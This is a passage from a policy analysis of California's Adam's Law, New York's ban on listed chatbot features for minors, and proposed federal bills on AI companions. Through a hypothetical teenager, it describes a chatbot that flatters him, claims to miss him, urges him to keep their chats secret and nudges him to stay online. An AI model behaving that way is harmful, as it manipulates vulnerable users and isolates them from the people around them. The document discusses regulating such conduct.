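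Those older teenagers get two exceptions. They may return to past conversations, as long as the operator does not use the stored text to build a lasting profile of them. The operator may also switch on full memory by default if it has effective safeguards to stop memory from weakening its other protections. For example, it could prevent the chatbot from bringing up earlier conversations on topics it has identified as risky, or limit how long a conversation can run.

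The evidence for switching off memory is thin, so a default that a parent can reverse is a more cautious response than a ban. The evidence for the time limits is also weak. Judging by OpenAI's figures for teenagers, the limits would rarely affect a typical ChatGPT user, but they would restrict the few who spend whole evenings on it. However, the law sets no cutoff time at night and doesn't specify how long a child must wait between one-hour sessions. The daily limit applies to each operator separately, so a child who reaches it on one company's chatbot can open another's.

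Operators must periodically remind children that they are talking to AI, promote parental controls, and let parents block access for children under 16. They must also have a protocol for suicide and self-harm. Lecher reports that an operator must alert parents if its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. But when a threat is credible and imminent, the text on CalMatters lets operators choose between notifying a linked parent, if that would not endanger the child, and connecting the child directly to a crisis line. When an operator knows that a death or serious self-harm resulted from the chats, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years.

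### How an operator learns a user's age

Many state laws protect minors only once an operator knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. This gives operators an incentive not to investigate users' ages. Adam's Law removes that incentive by requiring operators either to determine every user's age or to treat everyone as a child.

For apps, the first option relies on the Digital Age Assurance Act, a 2025 California law that takes effect in 2027. When someone sets up a phone or computer, the operating system collects the age of the device's main user. When that person downloads and opens an app, the developer must request an age signal, which places the user in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The signal contains no name or date of birth. The law treats a developer who receives it as knowing the user's age range. A chatbot operator can also use the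 third bracket to determine whether the exceptions for memory apply.

This is much less intrusive than asking every teenager for a passport, and industry groups that opposed the bill welcomed this approach because it spared companies from building a second system. The signal's accuracy depends on whoever set up the device. If Ewan had been using his mother's old phone with her settings still on it, the signal would have identified him as an adult.

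The signal may also be missing when someone uses a chatbot through a web browser. The operator must then meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law, which requires it to have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor". Eichen and Leong explain that the Attorney General's regulations under that law will define this standard. The version proposed in May 2026 accepts government identity documents, age estimates from facial analysis, and cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else. It does not accept a user's own statement of age. The Attorney General expected to finish the regulations by the end of the year.

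An operator that prefers not to check ages can give everyone the children's version. It may then change the default settings only for users it actually knows are adults, so a 45-year-old who wants the chatbot to remember him must still prove his age. This option would also protect vulnerable adults, such as a recent widower who talks to a chatbot until three in the morning. The rest of Adam's Law would not, because its new duties concern only children.

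### Assessments, audits and penalties

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess the risk that it will harm children and take reasonable steps to reduce that risk. The harms are physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child", serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The operator must describe its tests and justify any decision to use only public benchmarks. This requirement is useful because existing public tests such as CoMPASS simulate adults and cover a single conversation. But an operator could reasonably conclude that lost sleep and a few secrets are not severe harm, and leave emotional reliance out of its assessment, although the fourteen rules would still apply.

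The operator must also publish a child safety policy that explains in general terms how it meets the law's requirements, including those on the fourteen behaviours. Like a company's voluntary rules, this policy could support a claim of deception if the chatbot breaks it.

A chatbot already on the market must have its first independent audit by 1 January 2029 and another every two years. An operator must also arrange an audit before releasing a major change if its own risk assessment shows more danger to children. Until 2032, companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt. That probably includes most makers of specialised companion apps, including some that De Freitas and colleagues found pressuring users to stay.

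The auditor checks whether the operator has procedures for obeying the law and follows them. The report must describe the operator's safeguards, the tests of whether they work, and any material departures from the law. But the law does not require the auditor to talk to the chatbot. A company could pass with well-documented procedures and a chatbot that still pressures users to stay, unless the auditor questioned whether the company's own tests were good enough. The statute contains two versions of the audit section, and a separate auditing bill, AB 1405, determines which one applies. Both have the same timetable, but the version for use without AB 1405 adds rules on auditors' independence and requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury.

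Outsiders will learn little from these audits. The operator sends the Attorney General a summary and posts a "high-level" summary online. The Attorney General can obtain the full report only "for cause", and trade secrets may be removed from it first. The Attorney General must keep the report confidential but can use it in enforcement.

Certain public prosecutors, including the Attorney General, can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. If an operator negligently left notifications on for 10,000 children, the maximum would be $50 million. Of these prosecutors, only the Attorney General can ask a court to order an operator to change its behaviour. Prosecutors don't have to prove that any child was harmed.

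A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can sue over breaches of the rules on crisis protocols, reminders, default settings or the fourteen behaviours, and can seek damages, legal fees and a court order. Emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress", and financial harm must exceed $1,000. Ewan's mother would probably fail this test. She could still complain to the operator, which must have a channel for reports, and, from 2028, to the Attorney General. Unlike a parent in 2025, she could name the rule she believed the chatbot had broken. Families with more serious cases can also still sue under product liability and negligence law, because the new duties add to existing ones.

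| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The law takes effect, including the duty to determine age or protect everyone |
| 1 July 2027 | Risk assessments, published policies, crisis protocols, default settings, the fourteen rules, and limits on advertising and data |
| 1 January 2028 | The Attorney General's complaint channel; first deadline for testing safety controls with children and parents |
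| 1 January 2029 | First audits of large operators |
| 1 January 2032 | The audit exemption for smaller operators ends |

Adam's Law appears to leave a gap in the first half of 2027. It repeals SB 243's special duties towards known minors without delaying the repeal, but the duties that replace them do not begin until July. During those months, operators may have no duty under either law to remind a child to take a break. SB 243's duties towards all users continue.

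### How the bill changed between June and August

Legislators rewrote the bill twice in its last two weeks, on 17 and 28 August. The drafts on CalMatters show that the bill became more specific about conduct and weaker on enforcement.

| Subject | 25 June draft | 17 August draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | No "excessively sycophantic" responses | No excessive praise or flattery | Same as 17 August |
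| Emotional attachment | No rule | Chatbot may not express it | Rule removed; chatbot may not claim to be capable of emotion |
| General duty to avoid unreasonable risk | None | Included | Removed |
| Push notifications | Off at night and in school hours | Off | Off |
| Audits | Every year, once the Attorney General had written regulations | From July 2027, then every two years | From January 2029, then every two years |
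| Audit reports | Confidential, with an annual public summary by the Attorney General | Redacted copy published | Operator publishes a high-level summary |
| Damages for families | Actual and punitive | Actual and punitive | Actual only |

Under the June draft, a response was "sycophantic" if it endorsed what the user liked or wanted and its main aim or result was to keep the user engaged. It was excessively sycophantic if it was likely to substantially subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision-making or choice, a test taken from California's existing definition of manipulative design. To apply this definition, an inspector would have had to find out why a chatbot agreed with a child, or whether its agreement kept the child online, and then estimate the effect on the child's autonomy. Industry groups called the definition subjective and asked for a ban on "specific, identifiable conduct"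 instead. Their objection helped to produce the most detailed conduct rules in the law, as the August drafts replaced the single word with separate rules on romance, special understanding, emotional reliance and flattery.

However, the new wording omits agreement, which Cheng and colleagues found to cause harm even when the chatbot's tone was neutral. Suppose Ewan complains every night that his mother is unreasonable, and the chatbot simply agrees. It has neither praised nor flattered him, so the final text may not cover these replies. The June definition could have covered them if the agreement kept him chatting and impaired his judgement.

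The general duty lasted only eleven days. It would have required operators to ensure that a chatbot did not pose an unreasonable risk of one of the listed harms to a minor, much like the duty of care that Fraser and colleagues favour. *A Victory for Children*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office, presents the law as covering manipulative replies that "promote isolation from friends and family". But none of the fourteen rules stops a chatbot from telling a boy that his classmates are not worth his time. Under the August draft, an operator would have had to consider that risk, at least where it could foresee severe harm. Now a family would have to rely on negligence law.

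The final amendments also removed a clause that made every forbidden output a separate violation, and another that would have let the Attorney General write regulations. Removing the first protects operators from enormous penalties for scattered errors. Removing the second will probably cause more trouble, because phrases such as "disproportionate to the context" need examples, and no agency now has clear power under this law to supply them. Operators may have to wait for a judge to decide when praise is disproportionate.

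### Objections from industry and from child-safety groups

TechNet, a technology trade group, argued that the state should first see whether SB 243 worked, and that operators would face two sets of rules on reminders, sexual material and crises. The legislature removed much of the overlap by repealing SB 243's duties towards known minors, but it did not wait for results. SB 243's annual reports, which begin in July 2027, will count matters such as crisis referrals, so legislators would have learned little from them about flattery or claims of friendship.

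TechNet also objected that fixed limits on time and memory suit a companion app better than an assistant that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork. The exceptions for older teenagers partly address this objection, but a 17-year-old whose parents never link an account is still limited to two hours a day, even in the week before an exam. California accepted this drawback to protect children whose parents are not paying attention.

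The Civil Justice Association of California, which represents businesses, criticized the audits. It argued that auditors need clear standards, that even career researchers disagree about how technology affects young people, and that European audits of online platforms have cost companies millions of dollars and never seem to end. This is a persuasive argument against asking an auditor whether a chatbot damages children's emotional development, but a much weaker one against asking whether memory is off or how often the chatbot told a simulated 14-year-old that it had feelings. The legislature reduced the burden through the two-year cycle, the revenue threshold, and permission to reuse similar audits and to audit comparable chatbots together. Specifying a few standard tests could have reduced the burden further.

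The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, warned that the June ban on sycophancy was so vague that it might violate the First Amendment. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied by citing the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that an AI system has no free speech rights of its own, although restricting it may violate people's rights. They also cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as software makes more of the choices. They acknowledged an opposing view that people who carefully shape a model to express their own opinions may be speaking through it.

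The staff added that the bill mostly restricted statements that would expose an adult to criminal or civil liability for making them to a child. That fairly described much of the June draft, but it fits the final law less well. An adult who praises a child's drawings too much, or claims to understand the child better than anyone, has usually committed no offence. The rules on memory, notifications and time limits are easier to defend, because they restrict features without dictating what the chatbot writes. If a court struck down some of the fourteen rules, the law's severability clause would keep the rest in force.

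Some child-safety groups thought the bill was too weak. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego opposed the spring version because it did not ban companies from emotionally manipulating children to keep them coming back. It also objected to protecting children only from "severe" emotional harm. The August rules largely address the first criticism, and they apply without proof of harm, but the word "severe" remains in the risk assessment. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, wanted the protections to cover adults too, but the law covers adults only when an operator chooses to protect everyone.

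A teachers' union, CFT, asked for a clear ban on programming chatbots to simulate "emotional intimacy, affection, or friendship" with children. The final text forbids romance but still allows a chatbot to call itself a child's friend, provided that it doesn't claim to have feelings, a special understanding of the child or a role as the child's emotional support. The Children's Advocacy Institute and another group, Parent Collective, had offered to support the bill if it borrowed from stricter legislation that New York's lawmakers had just passed. Parent Collective was still registered as an opponent on the day of the final vote.

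## New York's ban on listed chatbot features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill S9051B, which the two groups wanted California to borrow from, into law on 28 October 2026. California requires operators to take reasonable measures against bad behaviour towards children, whereas New York lists twelve kinds of chatbot feature that operators may not provide to a user until they have established that the user is not a minor. Common Sense Media called the New York law "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country", according to AFP's *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children* (2026).

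### The companion law of 2025

New York already had a chatbot law. Pluribus News' *N.Y. enacts companion chatbot guardrails* reports that the state was the first to regulate companion chatbots, through a state budget provision that took effect on 5 November 2025. According to a New York State Senate summary, operators must have a protocol that detects suicidal thoughts or self-harm and directs the user to crisis services. They must also remind users that they are not talking to a human, at least once a day and during chats that last more than three hours.

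Hochul justified that law by pointing to young people who turn to AI for friendship "in a time of unprecedented loneliness", according to WSHU (2025). Yet its two duties hardly affect those friendships. Under the law, a companion app could have told Ewan every night that it was quiet without him, as long as it also told him once a day that it was software.

The 2025 law covers systems that simulate a sustained human relationship by retaining earlier conversations, asking unsolicited emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue, according to *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo in which The Business Council, a New York business lobby, opposed the new bill. The 2026 law restricts much the same behaviour when the user is a child. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, noticed this reversal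 for emotional questions, which helped identify aompanion under the 2025 law and became an unsafe feature a year later. The 2025 law remains in force, so operators of companion apps will have to obey both.

The new law also covers many more products. It applies to any generative AI system that people can write or talk to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", whether or not the company markets it as a companion. ChatGPT and Gemini appear to qualify. This broad scope makes sense if most emotional support from AI comes from general-purpose assistants, but it also covers homework tutors and coding tools.

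### The twelve features

The signed text is the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026). The table sorts its twelve clauses into ten groups and applies them to Ewan's chatbot.

| Group | What the feature does | Would it cover Ewan's chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| False claims of humanity or feeling (two clauses) | Suggests that the chatbot is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or has human emotions; deceives minors about its being a machine | Probably, when it said it was always quiet without him |
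| Relationship roles | States or implies a personal or professional relationship, or a position of authority | Yes, when it hinted at a friendship |
| Opinions and emotional appeals | Presents output as the chatbot's own opinion, or appeals to emotion, even if the user asked | Yes, if it told him what it thought of his comic |
| Flattery | Flatters the user or is sycophantic | Probably, when it praised every page |
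| Unprompted emotional questions | Raises the user's feelings beyond a direct response to a prompt | Probably, when it messaged him to ask how lunch went |
| Old disclosures | Uses health or personal matters that the user disclosed more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session | Yes, when it brought up lunch the next day |
| Secrecy and isolation | Encourages the user to keep the chats secret, withdraw from people or avoid seeking help | Yes, when it suggested keeping the chats between them |
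| Engagement above safety | Optimises engagement in a way that overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails | Probably not, when it offered an idea at bedtime |
| Harmful content (two clauses) | Promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse; produces sexually explicit or abuse material | No |
| Features added by regulation | Simulates companionship or deceives minors in some other way that the Attorney General has identified | Not yet |

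Several of these clauses fill gaps in Adam's Law. New York forbids a chatbot to call itself a child's friend or even to suggest that it has emotions, which makes the remark about quiet evenings much harder to defend. The ban on "sycophancy" should cover a chatbot that agrees every night that Ewan's mother is unreasonable, and the clause on isolation should cover one that tells him his classmates are not worth his time.

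The list does less to protect users who try to end a conversation. According to Brinsa, the sponsor complained in a memo about chatbots that simulate sadness when young users cast them aside, which the clause on emotional appeals covers. But a hint about the next chapter, the kind of reply that kept people longest in the farewell experiments, is neither an emotional appeal nor a claim of friendship. The clause on engagement does little to help because it applies only when engagement overrides a safety guardrail. Operators write their own guardrails, so the clause barely restricts a company that has few of them. New York also has no time limits and no general ban on notifications, so the chatbot could still message Ewan every afternoon, as long as it did not ask about his feelings or mention anything personal from the day before.

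### Restricted until the operator has checked

An operator may provide a listed feature only to a user who is not a "covered minor", meaning someone the operator actually knows to be under 18. The operator must also have used an approved method to determine that the user is not a covered minor.

These conditions can work together, although the Business Council argued that they contradict each other because the first depends on what the operator knows and the second makes it find out. The second stops an operator from avoiding the law by never asking anyone's age, while the first seems to protect an operator that checked properly and was deceived. If Ewan got through a sound age check with his cousin's help, the operator would probably not break the law by treating him as an adult, at least until it learned the truth. If he then mentioned his fourteenth birthday in a chat, a court might have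 to decide whether the company "knew" what he had told its software.

An operator could remove the listed features for everyone instead of checking ages, though some news reports say only that companies must verify ages. Until the state's own age-assurance rules are in force, an operator that checks ages must offer more than one method. At least one method must either avoid government identity documents or let the user remain anonymous to the operator. The operator may take a user's word alone that they are a child, but not that they are an adult. It must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires keeping it.

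Adults who open a chatbot account get the restricted version until they prove their age. A single check removes the protection, and a recently widowed man who wants company at night has a good reason to complete it. A New York parent cannot consent to any of the listed features for a child, whereas California lets a parent switch memory back on. The New York rules are also the same for a 7-year-old and a 17-year-old. *Comments on NY S 9051* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, objects to treating such different users alike and proposes covering only children under 13. The legislature kept the limit at 18.

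The law exempts systems for customer service and information about a business's products, systems for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance", and systems that businesses use internally. The first two exemptions apply only if the chatbot cannot respond on topics outside its stated purpose, which is hard to meet for a language model that has learned from text about nearly everything. No exemption is specifically for education, so the supplier of a school's reading assistant would have to fit it into the second exemption or remove the listed features.

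### Enforcement by the Attorney General

Only the Attorney General can enforce the law. A court can order an operator to stop, to pay damages and restitution, and to give up its profits, which can include destroying unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. Civil penalties can reach $25,000 per violation. The text does not specify whether each message, conversation or child counts as a separate violation. If a court counted one violation per child, an operator that wrongly provided a feature to 10,000 children would face up to $250 million, five times California's maximum for the same number of negligent violations. The Attorney General does not have to prove that any child was harmed or that the operator was careless, and the operator gets no grace period to correct a mistake.

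It is also unclear how often a chatbot must do one of the listed things before its operator is liable. The law defines unsafe features as design features that do one of these things "at any point" in an interaction. According to Brinsa, the Future of Privacy Forum points out that a single unexpected output might therefore make an operator liable. The operator could answer that the law forbids features, and that one stray sentence in a million conversations is a malfunction. This reading is reasonable, but no court has adopted it. Any language model will occasionally write that it is happy to help, so a company's legal risk depends heavily on which reading prevails.

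The Attorney General can reduce the uncertainty by issuing regulations, which the law authorises "as necessary to effectuate and enforce" it. These could define a session or set a test for sycophancy. The Attorney General can also add features to the list if they simulate companionship or deceive minors. The Business Council objected to an open-ended power of this kind because companies would have to comply with changing requirements. However, the power lets the state respond to new tactics without another bill.

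Ewan's mother could not sue under this law herself, but she could submit a complaint through a website that the Attorney General must maintain. The operator's terms of service could not take away the state's remedies.

### From introduction to signature

She could have done so under the bill's first version. Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced the bill in January 2026 after working on it with the Attorney General's office and Common Sense Media, according to New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots* (2026). The signed version is stricter in some ways and weaker in others than the original text, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026).

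| Subject | As introduced | As signed |
|---|---|---|
| First-person words | Chatbot may not call itself "I", "my" or "me" | Rule removed |
| Characters | No suggestion of being any individual or character | Only characters who are human, alive or have human emotions |
| Flattery | Unlawful when the chatbot puts it above the user's safety | Unlawful without that condition |
| Serious physical harm to others | Chatbot may not promote or facilitate it | Rule removed |
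| Injured users | May sue, including for punitive damages | May not sue under this law |
| Developers | Liable in private suits, along with operators | No longer named |
| Narrow tools | No exemption for research or technical help | Exempt if they cannot leave their topic |
| Age checks | At least one method that protects privacy | Several methods; a user's claim to be an adult is not enough |
| Start | 180 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

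The ban on "I" would have applied to every chatbot on the market. The Business Council gave the example of a shopping assistant that says "I found three options for you". The next version of the New York State Senate bill dropped this rule and the private right of action, and widened the rule on flattery.

The loss of private suits matters more. Under the first version, if a user self-harmed after a chatbot had encouraged it, a court would have presumed that the chatbot contributed to the injury unless the defendant proved otherwise. Families like the Raines would not have had to prove causation. The Business Council argued that the presumption, combined with punitive damages, would attract lawyers looking for settlements and threaten small educational companies. It called enforcement by the Attorney General the "more appropriate model", and the legislature chose that model. Families can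 still sue under product liability and negligence law, but without the presumption.

The final section of the signed act sets the starting date at 1 January 2027. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, and LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, report the same date. However, Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gave 1 June 2027, and Stanciuc (2026), in *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*, quotes the governor's office as promising the rules only "in the coming months". New York governors sometimes sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it later, and record the agreement in an approval memo, but the memo cannot move the date by itself. Unless the legislature changes the date, operators have about nine weeks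 between signature and enforcement.

### A tutor, an allergy and a pirate

Few people would defend the way Ewan's chatbot behaved. The drafting is better tested on uses that worried nobody.

The Business Council gave "I think you did a great job on that answer" as an example of harmless speech that the bill would forbid. If a tutoring app said this to a 13-year-old who had just finished a difficult set of equations, a court would probably allow it under the clause on flattery as long as the work deserved praise, because flattery ordinarily means excessive or insincere praise. The clause on opinions is harder to avoid because "I think" presents the praise as the chatbot's own view, which the law forbids even when the pupil asks for it. The app could comply by writing "All four equations balance, and you found the mistake in the third one yourself", which is arguably better teaching.

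Other changes would limit the tutor more. Introducing itself as "your chemistry tutor" may imply a professional relationship, and saying "I'm proud of you" suggests a human emotion. The Future of Privacy Forum asks whether a similar sentence would count as encouragement or flattery, but the clause on emotions seems the more direct obstacle. The tutor also could not remember that the pupil is dyslexic, since this is surely health or personal information. She could choose a setting for short sentences, but even that choice might count as personal information.

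An example from the Future of Privacy Forum shows most clearly that the ban is too broad. A child tells a chatbot about a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot may not use what the child said about the allergy, because it is health information from an earlier session. New York's ban has no exception for safety, whereas California's definition of memory excludes information that an operator needs to keep a child safe. The operator may store the information, as Brinsa notes, but that does not help the child if the chatbot cannot act on it.

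The chatbot can partly solve this problem by telling every user that the bar contains peanuts. An operator could perhaps also let a parent enter allergies on a separate page, because the clause covers only information acquired "from the user". Neither remedy works for a more serious version of the problem. Suppose that on Monday a girl writes that she wants to die, and on Tuesday she asks how many tablets are in a packet. Her second message is dangerous mainly because of the first. An operator could argue that a separate safety program, which alerts staff or shows a helpline number, is not a feature of the chatbot, but it should not have to rely on that argument. A one-sentence exception would make the argument unnecessary.

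In the third case, a 10-year-old asks a chatbot to play a pirate captain and help him look for treasure. The law forbids this because the pirate is a fictional human character. It would also forbid the chatbot from playing a dragon, because a dragon is alive, or a lonely robot, because the robot has human emotions. The ban applies even if the boy knows he is playing and the screen displays a reminder. A history teacher could not have a class interview a simulated Abraham Lincoln. The chatbot could still write a story in which Captain Mara is afraid of the sea, because the story does not suggest that the chatbot is Mara.

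New York has reason to worry about chatbot characters. Sewell Setzer grew attached to one, and his first evening with it may have looked much like a treasure hunt. But the clause on relationships already forbids a character from becoming a child's friend or lover. The ban on playing human characters adds protection only when a child becomes attached to a character that never claims any tie to the child, and it prevents much ordinary play.

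### What a list of features can and cannot do

Enforcers and engineers can apply a list of banned features more easily than a general duty, but a list defines conduct by what the chatbot does, not why, and the same behavior can serve opposite purposes. For example, a chatbot can bring up something a user disclosed earlier to protect them ("You told me you're allergic") or to hurt them ("You told me nobody likes you").

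A legislature can narrow such a clause by adding a condition about purpose or effect, as the first version of New York's rule on flattery did. The signed rule has no such condition, although Gioino (2026), in *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*, describes it as applying to replies "built to keep kids engaged". The amendment made the rule easier to enforce but less fair to harmless chatbots, because the Attorney General no longer has to show that a chatbot put flattery ahead of safety. Exceptions for named uses would cause less difficulty, because an inspector can tell whether a remembered fact was an allergy without investigating anyone's motives.

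Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, warned that the law could restrict tutoring, homework help and coding assistants, and said that its vague language raised First Amendment concerns. The Business Council added that pupils who use AI because their families cannot afford a private tutor would lose the most. Its prediction that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from essential tools was about the first version and overstates the effect of the signed one, since a chatbot can explain chemistry without expressing opinions or feelings or having a name. But companies facing $25,000 penalties may well exclude children rather than risk a court ruling that their chatbots praise users too much.

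Neither Hochul nor the Attorney General appears to have answered these complaints directly. At the signing, Hochul spoke of chatbots that pose as children's friends, boyfriends and girlfriends. AFP reports that she also said chatbots would no longer be able to "keep sensitive information about a minor's emotional and physical health". This overstates the memory rule, which restricts the use of information and not its storage, but it suggests that the state meant to include health. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) quotes her statement as referring to "too many tragic incidents that should have been prevented", which is a reason to have a law but not to forbid the pirate.

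The amendments, which removed the ban on "I", ended private lawsuits and exempted narrow research and technical tools, are the closest thing to a reply. The Attorney General could settle some of the remaining doubts by regulation, for example by stating that accurate praise is not flattery. Only the legislature could add an exception for the peanut warning, because the statute expressly names health information and a regulation cannot contradict the statute.

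## Proposed federal rules in the United States, and the objections to them

New York's ban protects children in other states only if operators decide to apply it everywhere. Congress could set one standard for the whole country, and two Senate bills show the main choice it faces. The GUARD Act would keep everyone under 18 away from AI companions, while the CHAT Act 2.0 would let children use them but regulate how the chatbots behave.

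### A ban and a conduct standard

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, drafted the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) as a substitute text for an earlier bill of the same name. It defines an AI companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or an emotional interaction. The chatbot must also show lasting affection for the user, engage in exchanges in which the user makes emotional disclosures, or keep up a persona that presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a "social entity".

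By that definition, the same assistant could be a companion at some times and not at others. Ewan's chatbot was plainly not one when he asked about chemistry, but it arguably was when he mentioned eating alone and it replied kindly. An operator could comply by excluding minors or by giving them a version that never behaves like a companion. The second option would make the ban work as a very strict conduct standard. But the bill doesn't specify how sympathetic a reply may be before it counts as an emotional interaction, and with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation, many operators would probably give minors a cold chatbot or none at all.

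On the day the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, operators would have to freeze every existing companion account until the user proved they were an adult. A date of birth alone would not be enough. Operators could rely on identity documents, on bank, device or app store records based on such documents, or on another commercially reasonable method. They would have to repeat the check periodically.

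The bill would do little about how a companion treats adults who have passed the age check. A companion could still make a widower feel guilty for logging off, for example. Nearly every chatbot, companion or not, would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that it is AI, and could not claim to be human or a licensed professional. The bill would also create criminal offences, which mostly regulate content, with fines of up to $250,000 for knowingly or recklessly releasing a chatbot that engages minors in sexual exchanges or induces them to harm themselves or others.

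Senators Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the *CHAT Act 2.0* in July 2026, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). The bill would require operators to take "reasonable measures" to prevent a companion chatbot from misleading a minor into thinking it is human, creating emotional dependency, simulating a romance with a minor, or behaving in a way likely to make a minor see it as an "emotional partner".

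The bill then sorts products into three tiers. Educational chatbots that cannot offer companionship would have the lightest duties, such as reminding users every three hours that they are talking to a machine. Companion chatbots would have to give that reminder every hour and suggest a break every 90 minutes, and they could keep no memory of earlier chats with a minor except to comply with the law. Minors could use therapy chatbots only under the supervision of a licensed professional. The tiers depend partly on how people "reasonably" use a product, which could make companions hard to classify, because a teenager who turns to one for comfort may be using it for what the bill calls "quasi-therapeutic support".

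| Subject | GUARD Act | CHAT Act 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Main products covered | Chatbots that behave like companions | Chatbots that exist mainly for companionship, therapy or education |
| Minors | Barred from companions | Admitted to companions, with restrictions |
| Evidence of age | Documents, linked records or another reliable method | Age and date of birth |
| Parents | No role | Must be reachable; can monitor and limit use |
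| Enforcement | US and state attorneys general | Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general |
| Private suits under the bill | None | None |

The CHAT Act's biggest weakness is its scope. ChatGPT would probably fall outside it, because a general-purpose assistant does not exist primarily to simulate friendship and the bill also exempts productivity and research chatbots. The bill would then not cover the product Adam Raine used or most of the emotional support people get from AI. Such exemptions are sometimes deliberate. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have tried to shape state rules so that some of their main products are exempt.

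Husted and Kim leave "emotional dependency" undefined and focus on the result, so an inspector would have to read weeks of chats and judge the user's state of mind. California's legislators instead replaced a broad term with a list of things a chatbot may not say or do. The federal wording could benefit adults, because the ban on romance applies to "a minor user" but the rule on dependency has no such limit. A court could therefore read it as protecting everyone, although the bill's title and purpose suggest that it covers only minors.

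Suppose Ewan had used a companion app covered by the CHAT Act. The app could not have stored what he said about his lonely lunches. His mother would have learned of the account if the operator had contacted her at the address he gave. But if he had entered a false birth year, he would have received almost none of this protection. The GUARD Act's age checks would be much harder for him to get past.

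### Where the bills stand

Congress has passed neither bill. In August 2026, JCOTS listed the GUARD Act's status as introduced, and neither bill appears to have reached a vote of the full Senate since. Both will lapse unless this Congress passes them before it ends in early January 2027.

The House overwhelmingly approved a weaker package of child-safety rules on 29 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). This appears to be the KIDS Act, which JCOTS lists as having passed the House. The Act would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, give minors crisis resources and remind them to take a break after three hours. It contains nothing on romance, flattery or dependence. Some senators called the House package "toothless", and a Senate committee later advanced four proposals of its own on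 addictive design and chatbots, as Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports.

Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in June, partly because children rely on chatbots for emotional support, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz proposed a bill that would let parents set time limits and turn off notifications. An earlier bill from Hawley and Dick Durbin, the AI LEAD Act, would apply product liability law to AI systems, settling by statute a question that Judge Conway answered for only one app.

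In November, Hawley and Durbin were trying to use the annual defence bill to pass a measure on child sexual exploitation. Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that they had also just introduced a bill to stop companies from forcing cases about children harmed online into private arbitration. The bill does not set rules for how chatbots behave, but it could matter a great deal to families who sue, because arbitration usually keeps a company's internal records out of public view.

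### What the Federal Trade Commission can do now

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices, under tests similar to those in Florida's law. If an operator promised that its companion never encourages dependence but its logs showed otherwise, the FTC could bring a deception case without a new statute.

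An unfairness case about Ewan would be harder, because the FTC would have to show substantial injury. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the agency said emotional harm would not ordinarily be enough, although risks to health could be. A suicide attempt would probably meet that test, but a month of lost sleep and secrecy might not.

The FTC can also demand information. In September 2025 it sent orders to Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. JCOTS quotes the FTC as seeking to learn what steps the companies had taken "to evaluate the safety of their chatbots when acting as companions". The FTC also asked how they limited use by children and what they told parents about the risks. The answers could include information researchers lack, such as a company's own tests of how a chatbot's affection affects how long users stay. However, such an order doesn't require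 a company to change its chatbot.

In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. These could include safeguards for children, but the investigation does not seem to be specifically about companionship.

The FTC enforces detailed rules on the data of children under 13, but it has no written standard for how a chatbot may treat a child, so it has to argue each case from general principles. It also usually cannot obtain civil penalties for a first unfair or deceptive act unless the company has broken an existing rule or order. The CHAT Act would fill both gaps. It would treat each breach as a violation of an FTC rule, so penalties would be available from the first breach, and it would let the agency write further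 rules by a faster procedure than it normally has to follow for unfair practices. The FTC could then define emotional dependency, which the bill does not.

### State laws and the argument over overriding them

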